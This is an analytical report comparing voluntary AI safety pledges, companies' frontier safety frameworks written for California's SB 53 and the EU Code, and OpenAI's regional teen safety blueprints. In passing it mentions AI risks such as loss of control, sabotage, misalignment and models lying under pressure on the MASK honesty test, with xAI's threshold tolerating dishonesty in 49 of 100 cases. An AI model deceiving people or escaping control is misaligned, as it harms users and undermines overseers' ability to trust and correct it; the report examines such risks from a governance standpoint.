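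- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

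The auditor only has to establish whether the company's controls work as the company intended. Seoul signers agreed to answer a broader question, which is whether a model is too dangerous to release. None of the four layers sets a threshold, commits the company to holding back a model, or requires it to publish the auditor's findings.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies already did some of what the accord covers or had promised it before. The article quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs can reduce the risks.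 Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, says in the same article that the accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

The administration can still put pressure on signers. Trump chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead an AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a lab that lied publicly about its audits. In October the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). After the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, a lab could reasonably feel more bound by a voluntary promise to this White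 House than by one it made in Seoul or New Delhi.

### Who signed what

The table covers the largest developers and a few others whose choices are informative. The EU column uses the European Commission's list as of September 2026, which has 21 full signatories and one partial signatory, xAI.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | China 2024 | EU Code 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | White House 2026 |
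|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | – | Yes | – | Safety chapter only | – | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes (one source) | – |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
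| Cohere | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes (one source) | – |
| Mistral AI | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Apple | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zhipu | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Sarvam AI | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |

The New Delhi column is the least certain because it relies on a consultancy and press reports rather than an official list of signatories. The Asia Group names eleven companies. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine of them, all but Amazon and Cohere. The Asia Group's list includes Anthropic twice, so another company may have been left out by mistake. A dash for xAI or Nvidia is therefore weaker evidence in this column than in the others.

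OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed every pledge outside China, so their signatures barely differ between countries. Any difference in how they treat users has to be found in their documents or products.

Meta signed pledges in Washington, Seoul and New Delhi but refused to sign the EU's Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Google signed the Code despite its own concern that the Code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe.

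An objection to the Code's copyright chapter cannot fully explain why Meta refused to sign, because Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. Meta had already made a similar promise in Seoul. One important difference is that Meta decides for itself whether it has kept its Seoul promise, whereas the AI Office would judge whether it had followed the Code.

The White House accord supports this reading. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted it. The accord brings in an outside auditor but has no regulator or penalties. Meta is evidently willing to accept some outside scrutiny if it can hire the auditor. This is also consistent with Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty, since a pledge with no legal force creates much less of it.

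Meta's refusal is not in itself regulatory arbitrage, because its duties under the AI Act are the same either way.

xAI gave its reasons in July 2025, when it announced that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an overreach.

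DeepSeek and Alibaba signed in China but not in Seoul or the EU, and neither appears to have given a public reason. The Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI did sign in Seoul, but no major Chinese lab is on the European Commission's list of signatories.

DeepSeek may also have had little reason to sign the Code's safety chapter when it came out. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter the model uses, times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. DeepSeek reported that V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. This would not explain why DeepSeek did not sign the copyright chapter, because the Act's copyright duties do not depend on compute. The explanation also becomes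 weaker as DeepSeek trains larger models.

Companies do not always sign the least demanding pledge. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, though both had already signed the EU's more demanding Code. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to the accord.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

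The 2023 commitments have had the most thorough check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an outside red team or a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signers on each. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues also note that the companies' promises stayed in place after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

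The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with four (13%). The top six companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, each scored at least 60%. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A zero means that outsiders could not confirm from the company's publications that it had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that its models were easy to steal. Wang and colleagues partly blame the White House for this, because it created no way to monitor the commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required signers to report anything publicly, and a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping attackers. Some of the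 companies also develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them.

Early signers tended to score higher, but signing may not have caused this. The first group included most of the largest labs, which had more staff to do safety work and write about it. The study did not compare signers with companies that did not sign, or measure how much signers changed after signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report on what they have done about each promise six months after making a commitment. None of the later voluntary pledges requires such a report.

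The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each signer promised to publish a document by a known date. In 2025, the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, all of them Seoul signers. The other eight of the twenty signers had not published one: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Nine of the eleven American signers had published a policy, but none of the three Chinese signers had.

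Some of the eight may have published since, and Mistral AI now has a stronger reason to, because it signed the EU's Code. Inflection's missing document matters less than Zhipu's or MiniMax's, because Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft before the summit, whereas the other two continued to release large models. California's SB 53 now requires OpenAI and the other developers it covers to publish a framework and follow it, while a similar company that no such law covers can ignore its Seoul promise without penalty.

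Under the New Delhi pledge, companies have until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to publish their findings on usage. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any of them had reported progress under the pledge. Anthropic could keep this part of its promise by continuing to publish the statistics it already releases. For the promise on evaluations, the pledge does not specify how many languages or what kinds of test would be enough. Around the time of the New Delhi summit, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organizations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI.

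The White House accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the six signers agreed on some with the task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

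## Safety frameworks written for California and for the EU

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul began as voluntary documents, but companies now also write them to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code. When the largest American labs name a law in their frameworks, it is California's or the EU's. People in India can read the same frameworks, but no Indian law prompted any of them.

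### One framework or two

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two frameworks, one for regulators and one for their own policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans. It uses the framework to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary statement of best practice.

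OpenAI made the same split in May 2026. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU Code. When OpenAI (2026) announced the second document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google has a single framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1. It names no statute except in a footnote, where SB 53 appears in a link to Anthropic's compliance announcement. Google probably still had the EU in mind, because the framework's risk areas closely match the Code's.

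xAI changed its legal reference point within six months. xAI (2025) wrote its December framework to comply with SB 53 and quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk in full. The revision by xAI (2026), effective 30 June, cites the EU Code and does not mention California. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers about a month later.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of a document first published in 2025, does not name a law as its basis, but some of its provisions resemble those of SB 53. Meta plans to send "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and to protect staff who report serious dangers.

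| Framework | Law named as its basis | Severe risks covered | Thresholds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness (April 2025) | None | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" capability | Company leadership, advised by a safety group |
| OpenAI, Governance (May 2026) | SB 53 and EU Code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation | Three tiers per risk, none for manipulation | OpenAI, advised by the same group; Irish board oversees for the EU |
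| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling (2026) | None | Biological and chemical weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Capability thresholds in words | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, Compliance (December 2025) | SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; sabotage and loss of control; manipulation | Tiers | Not named in Anthropic's summary |
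| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | None | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | "Critical" levels, plus lower "tracked" levels for some risks | "The appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, December 2025 | SB 53 | Malicious use; loss of control | Two numerical limits | Not named |
| xAI, June 2026 | EU Code | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation | None stated | Not named |
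| Meta, version 2 | None | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | "Moderate", "high" and "critical" risk | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

Each company decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic, unusually, also requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, to approve a risk report if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

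xAI's December framework was the only one of the eight with numerical limits on test results. The company would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Neither limit was very demanding, since a model could lie in 49 cases out of 100 and pass. But outsiders can at least check a published number.

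The June version omits both numbers. In it, xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", using a sentence identical to one OpenAI had published a month earlier. OpenAI's document then sets out its tiers, but xAI's contains none.

### Harmful manipulation, before and after the EU Code

The Code's treatment of manipulation can help trace the EU's influence on company frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares the Code with those frameworks, explains that signers must search for risks specific to their model and always include the four that the Code lists, one of which is harmful manipulation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, crimes and cyberattacks by unsupervised AI, and loss of control, but not manipulation. California is therefore unlikely to be the reason a company adds manipulation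 to its framework.

OpenAI once voluntarily treated persuasion as a severe risk. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had a "Critical" level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Under that version, OpenAI would not release such a model or develop it further. The blogger thezvi quotes the "Critical" threshold in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

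In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", a description that hardly fits a slow shift in public opinion. Fortune (2025) reported that some observers praised the update's clearer categories, while others criticized the removal of persuasion. thezvi accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI from dealing with it.

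Thirteen months later, OpenAI put manipulation back in a framework, this time its legal one. It publicly defines manipulation there as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI also accepts responsibility for managing the risk, and the AI Office can ask what the company is doing about it.

The EU rule has had less effect on how OpenAI decides to release a model. The document has three tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for those three risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing before release. The Preparedness Framework still leaves persuasion out.

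OpenAI's argument for monitoring has some merit, because an influence operation depends on many accounts, a target audience and a way to reach it, none of which exists in a laboratory test. But monitoring starts after public release, and a company can still measure beforehand whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one.

A model reaches Google's threshold for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google calls this threshold exploratory, and its framework gives no number for how much change is substantial or how much harm is severe. If a model reaches the threshold, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and its reviewers must accept that argument before a general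 release.

Suppose a company trains a model that is far better than its predecessors at changing how people vote. The frameworks would treat it as follows.

| Framework | Before release | What could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness, 2023 | OpenAI rates the model's persuasion risk | A rating above "medium" after safeguards |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, 2025 | No assessment of persuasion | Nothing in this framework |
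| OpenAI, Governance, 2026 | OpenAI considers the risk but has no tier to test against | A general rule against unacceptable risk, with no level defined for manipulation |
| Google, version 3.1 | Google tests the model against its threshold | Reaching the threshold, unless Google judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Meta, version 2 | No assessment of political manipulation | Nothing in this framework |

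OpenAI's public summary seems to fall short of the Code because it refers to "this risk tier" under manipulation without describing one. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signers must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for every systemic risk they identify. A threshold for manipulation is possible, since METR's (2025) example framework, which is based on the Code, has tiers for all four risks. OpenAI may have a manipulation tier in the longer framework it keeps for the EU. The phrase "this risk tier" could be left over from that framework, or it could be a drafting slip.

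The pattern across companies is better evidence of the EU's influence than OpenAI's case alone. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed the Code's safety chapter, and each lists harmful manipulation in at least one framework. Meta did not sign, and its framework does not list manipulation. The timing is also consistent with EU influence. Google introduced its manipulation threshold in September 2025, two months after the Code came out, and OpenAI and xAI added manipulation in the last ten weeks before enforcement began. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, its list of risks did not include manipulation, but by 23 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the same framework as covering it.

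Five companies are a small sample, and Meta differs from the others in more than its refusal to sign. It runs social networks and has long had separate policies on influence operations. Its framework excludes harms that "unfold gradually", which Meta handles through other safety processes, but covers large-scale scams, including the grooming of victims, as a cybersecurity risk. OpenAI says an earlier Meta framework helped inform the criteria OpenAI used to exclude persuasion.

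The Code probably led these companies to add manipulation to their lists. The lists apply to models that people use worldwide, so this is a modest Brussels effect. The protection it provides is more limited, because neither OpenAI nor xAI has published a level of manipulative ability at which it would have to act.

### How one document can satisfy two laws

OpenAI's legal framework works in both California and the EU because it uses "systemic risk" to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic ones. Its definition covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, "including" the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Those thresholds come from California's law, and the broader wording can also include EU risks that don't involve deaths.

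The list of risks also combines EU and California law. Manipulation comes from the EU, and the definition of loss of control uses California's wording to include acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. When two laws require similar documents, a company can take the longer list of risks from one and the more exact figures from the other.

Combining definitions can lose details. California's definition, which xAI quotes, counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed none would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths. The omission probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI also adopts California's full definition, but a reader who relied on the summary would get the threshold wrong.

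Some duties remain separate for California and the EU. OpenAI OpCo, an American company, is responsible for complying in California, while OpenAI Ireland is responsible in the EU, where its board oversees systemic risk. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI also promises to update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. People outside the EU have no such written assurance, even though they may be using the same models.

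A promise written for one jurisdiction might also apply in another if a company uses a combined document. OpenAI has designated its combined document as its framework for California, so the state's attorney general could argue that OpenAI must keep its promises on manipulation, even though Californian law doesn't mention manipulation. OpenAI could reply that those passages exist only for the EU. Either way, the attorney general would have little to enforce because the passages set no threshold.

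### Whether the law sets a floor or lets companies loosen their own policies

A company with two frameworks might treat the legal one as a minimum and promise more in the voluntary one. In that case, legal frameworks should contain protections that the company would otherwise have dropped. The company might also feel free to weaken the voluntary framework, since regulators now look at the legal one. Voluntary policies should then weaken once the law is in place, mainly at companies that keep two documents.

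Anthropic's case seems to support the idea that safety commitments are loosening. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would ensure that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pause commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which the company said it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

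Anthropic gives a different reason for the change, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may be less safe. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It also made the change openly, with a changelog. SB 53 would not have prevented the change even if Anthropic had used this policy as its legal framework, because the law lets a company revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification.

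Later revisions both expanded and reduced scrutiny of Anthropic's risk reports. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the reports. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) narrowed access to the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

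OpenAI's case fits the idea of a floor better. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025, before the Code was final or California had passed SB 53, and its legal framework later restored part of that coverage. The voluntary framework also remains stricter than the legal one in at least one respect. If a model reaches the Critical level in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The legal framework describes the capabilities in its third tier for weapons and cyberattacks in almost the same way, but does not promise to halt development at that tier.

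This arrangement limits OpenAI's legal exposure. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the framework the company designated, but the promise to halt development is in its separate, voluntary policy. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would take a legal risk by lying about the voluntary policy, but much less of one by changing it.

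The two documents use similar wording but also differ widely in what they count as severe. The Preparedness Framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, its minimum is 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for financial damage. OpenAI adopted the law's lower minimum in the other document, but it uses nearly the same capability thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks in both.

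Meta and xAI, which each have one framework, have also loosened their promises. In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta wrote that it would "stop development" of a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. In the matching sentence of version 2, Meta promises only to apply the measures in a table, which allow development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". xAI dropped its two numerical limits when it rewrote its framework around the EU Code.

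Competition explains why companies loosened their voluntary frameworks better than the legal frameworks do. Companies softened their promises whether or not they kept separate voluntary and legal frameworks, and OpenAI did so before the laws applied. Google can also consider rivals' weaker safeguards when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

The law seems to set a minimum for which risks companies write about and what they publish, but it has done much less to set one for the level of danger at which they must stop. This is partly because lawmakers built on the companies' own work. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, and CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. If companies now weaken their commitments, the next law modelled on their practice may also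 require less.

### What regulators see and the public does not

The public can read only part of what these companies write. OpenAI's legal framework is its complete framework for California but only a summary of its EU framework, which the AI Office can read in full. The AI Office also receives a report on each covered model, with the risk assessment results and the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. OpenAI publishes some of these details in the system cards it releases with new models.

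California receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, sometimes before the public knows those models exist. Meta's summary describes evidence from monitoring its staff's use of the models, and Meta promises faster updates if dangerous capabilities increase unusually quickly.

One of Google's commitments does not depend on any particular country's law. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google "aims to" share information with appropriate government authorities. This may include test results and plans for reducing the risk. The commitment is weaker than a duty, and Google decides which authorities are appropriate. They could include India's government, but it has no right to demand the information.

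Companies have good reasons to keep some of this confidential. Detailed accounts of how a model helped testers plan an attack, or of a company's security measures, could help attackers and thieves. xAI wrote in December that it might redact its publications for such reasons and give unredacted versions to vetted testers or government agencies. In some cases, Anthropic gives outside reviewers its risk reports with few redactions, and the reviewers then publish their conclusions. People in every country can therefore read an informed second opinion, although Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the approval of its trust.

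Because companies' full assessments are confidential, the difference between countries is larger than the public frameworks suggest. A regulator in Brussels can check the claims in a company's public summary against the full assessment, which a regulator in New Delhi cannot see.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could have scored 52% by adopting the best practices already found across the twelve. Most companies had not given a number for the risk they would tolerate or said at what capability they would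 pause development.

The study came out before the legal frameworks of 2026, so its scores do not show whether the EU Code improved companies' safety frameworks. xAI's two versions suggest that the effect could be mixed, because the June revision covers more risks than the December one but is less precise about limits. The study also assessed the documents, not how well companies follow them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades. The panel bases its grades on public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The grades cover safety frameworks as well as subjects such as current harms, governance and information sharing. No company received an overall grade above C+ in the December 2025 edition. France's Mistral AI came last in the Summer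 2026 edition.

Mistral is based in the EU and signed the whole Code, yet it ranked below companies from countries with weaker rules, which is not what one would expect if strict law produced the best safety practices. Part of the explanation may be that the index's panel relies on public evidence and gives little credit for a framework that only the AI Office can read. Mistral was among the Seoul signers that had no published framework in 2025, and it has far fewer staff than Google or OpenAI to write such documents. The grades also reflect the experts' judgement, including their views on which risks matter most, so a low grade is weaker evidence of a dangerous model than a failed safety test would be.

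## OpenAI's teen safety plans for the US, India, Japan and Europe

Between November 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI published four documents on how it protects teenagers, for example when they talk to a chatbot about dieting or suicide. These dangers are more ordinary than the disasters that safety frameworks deal with, such as engineered pandemics, and OpenAI covers them separately. Each document is for a different part of the world, so comparing the four shows what OpenAI changed for each audience.

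The *Teen Safety Blueprint* of November 2025 is the American version and mentions OpenAI's conversations with state attorneys general. It was never purely American, however, and MLex's *OpenAI sets out global ‘teen safety blueprint’ for AI providers, policy makers* (2025) treated it as a position for the whole industry. The Indian version came out in February 2026, a few days before the summit in New Delhi, and NDTV's *"Blackout Hours" And More Tools In OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint For India* (2026) quotes it at length. The Japanese version, OpenAI's *Protecting Teen ChatGPT Users* (2026), followed in March and consists of a "Global Policy" with a preface and a chapter for Japan. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) appeared in May and covers the UK as well as the EU.

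### What stays the same

All four plans work the same way. OpenAI estimates which users are under 18 and gives them a stricter version of ChatGPT, and parents can add controls. If the company can't tell how old someone is, it applies the stricter version.

OpenAI's rules for minors hardly vary across the four plans. ChatGPT should not role-play sexual or violent scenes with them, help them with dangerous stunts or illegal substances, or reinforce harmful ideas about their bodies. Parents can link their account to their teenager's by email, turn off ChatGPT's memory, set "blackout hours" and receive an alert if the teenager seems to intend self-harm. Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI details safeguards for teens in India*, a repost of an Indian news report, lists nearly all of these rules and controls for India.

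OpenAI repeats some sentences almost word for word. In the Indian, Japanese and European plans, for example, it writes that age-estimation tools should collect as little sensitive personal data as possible while still telling teenagers from adults. In the European plan it links this to "core European principles", but it had made the same promise in the Indian plan three months earlier.

### Where the texts differ

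| | US, November 2025 | India, February 2026 | Japan, March 2026 | Europe, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and privacy | Safety comes before privacy | Safety comes before privacy | Safety comes before privacy | No ranking; proportionality, data minimisation and fundamental rights |
| Self-harm | AI should not depict it | AI should not depict or encourage it | AI should not depict it | AI should not encourage it |
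| Police | OpenAI notifies them of imminent danger if it cannot reach parents | No such step in press reports | No such step | No such step |
| Emotional attachment | AI should not replace a therapist or best friend | Not in press reports | AI should not replace a therapist or best friend | AI should not pose as conscious, a friend, a romantic partner or a human authority |
| Local facts | Talks with state attorneys general | 62% of teenagers use shared devices | About 60% of high school students have used generative AI | Existing EU and UK laws; partnerships with schools and universities |
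| Main audience | AI companies, then lawmakers | AI companies and families | AI companies and the Japanese public | Lawmakers |

The plans differ most visibly on privacy. In the Indian plan, OpenAI writes that "we prioritise safety ahead of privacy and freedom". When OpenAI (2026) announced the Japanese plan, it wrote that safety comes first for teenagers even when this limits convenience, privacy or freedom of use. OpenAI makes no such statement in the European plan, where it writes that empowerment and protection "must go hand in hand".

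Leaving the principle out of the European plan may make little difference in practice. Safety and privacy conflict most directly when a teenager tells ChatGPT about wanting to die and does not want a parent to know. In that case, OpenAI takes the same position in Europe as everywhere else, asking lawmakers to require companies to alert parents by default if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked.

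The wording on self-harm could matter more. *Romeo and Juliet* ends with two suicides. A chatbot barred from depicting suicide would have trouble summarizing the last act for a student, while one barred only from encouraging suicide could do it easily. But the looser rule would also let a chatbot write a teenager a graphic story about a character who cuts herself, as long as the story didn't encourage self-harm. OpenAI calls the European list a "minimum policy baseline", meaning the least any AI company should do, so ChatGPT may be stricter.

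The European plan is weaker on privacy but not overall, because it goes further in other places. OpenAI wants parents with linked accounts to be notified promptly when a child changes or turns off a safety setting, which is not among the parental controls in the Japanese text. It also wants the law to ban designs that exploit children's trust or encourage them to keep secrets from their parents.

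The European text is also aimed more at lawmakers, and each of its five chapters ends with a list of what European regulation should do. OpenAI hoped that its November text would be a "practical starting point" for policymakers too, according to MLex, but it addressed most of that text to other AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) reports five suggestions for those companies and says that OpenAI was also trying to get into more schools, which require this kind of safety framework. Because OpenAI wants European lawmakers to adopt its ideas, it has an obvious reason not to tell them that privacy comes second.

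### Place or date

OpenAI published the four texts over six months, so a difference between two countries may really be a change of mind between two dates.

The absence of the police step from the European text doesn't seem specific to Europe. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* mentioned "potentially involving law enforcement" in rare cases of acute distress, and the American text repeated this in November. By March 2026, the step was missing from the "Global Policy" in the Japanese text, two months before the European text came out. OpenAI may have dropped the step everywhere, or it may have kept it for Americans and left it out of the texts it publishes abroad.

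OpenAI has practical reasons to treat the US separately on calling the police. To send police to a teenager's home in Osaka, it would have to know where the teenager is, which police force to call and whether Japanese law allows it to share the conversation. A second US edition of the plan would settle the question, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one. The company might also call the police in Japan without having said in writing that it would.

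The ranking of safety over privacy is harder to date. It still appeared in the Japanese text in March but not in the European one in May. In June, shortly before the G7 summit in Évian, France, OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* set out nine principles for governments everywhere. None of them ranks safety above privacy, and one would bar companies from selling minors' personal information. OpenAI may therefore have been dropping the ranking worldwide. But it wrote the principles for the heads of government at the summit, an audience much like the one for the European text, so the omission may instead reflect the audience.

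Two other documents suggest that the audience mattered more than the date. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave in every country. According to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, they start with a commitment to put teen safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". OpenAI mentions those principles approvingly in the European text, and it repeated the commitment to "put teen safety first" in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* in August 2026. ChatGPT is therefore supposed to put safety first for teenagers in Europe too, although OpenAI left this out of its summary for European lawmakers. The August wording does not name privacy as one of the goals that must give way, so the date may explain part of the change.

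For self-harm, there is some evidence of a change over time. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists depictions of self-harm among the content that ChatGPT reduces for minors. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page updated in late November 2026, has almost the same list without that item. Both lists give only examples, and OpenAI still describes self-harm as a high-risk area with its own safeguards. But the help page is for users in all countries, so the softer European wording may now reflect a general policy.

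### What teenagers get in each market

OpenAI introduced age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. To estimate whether a user is under 18, the system considers the age they gave, how long the account has existed, when and how they use it, and what general topics they discuss. If it classifies the user as probably a minor, ChatGPT applies the stricter version. An adult can reverse this by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or an identity document.

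When OpenAI rolled out age prediction in January, it wrote that the EU would get the system "in the coming weeks to account for regional requirements". *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reported this the same day. More than fourteen weeks later, OpenAI wrote in the European text that the system would come to the EU "soon".

The delay affected teenagers who had lied about their age. Those who gave their true date of birth received the protections for minors in every country. But a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 could use the adult version in the EU, while in the US the system might have detected that the user was a minor. If the "regional requirements" were data protection rules, Europe's stricter law left some children with less protection for several months.

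Adults in Europe had a little more privacy while OpenAI's age prediction had yet to launch there, because the system has to analyse adults' habits too in order to find teenagers who have lied about their age. Users who object can have Persona, an outside company, check their age instead, and OpenAI then stops running predictions on their accounts, but they have to give Persona a selfie or a passport. The product OpenAI promised to bring to Europe therefore puts child safety ahead of some of everyone's privacy, despite what the company writes about proportionality there.

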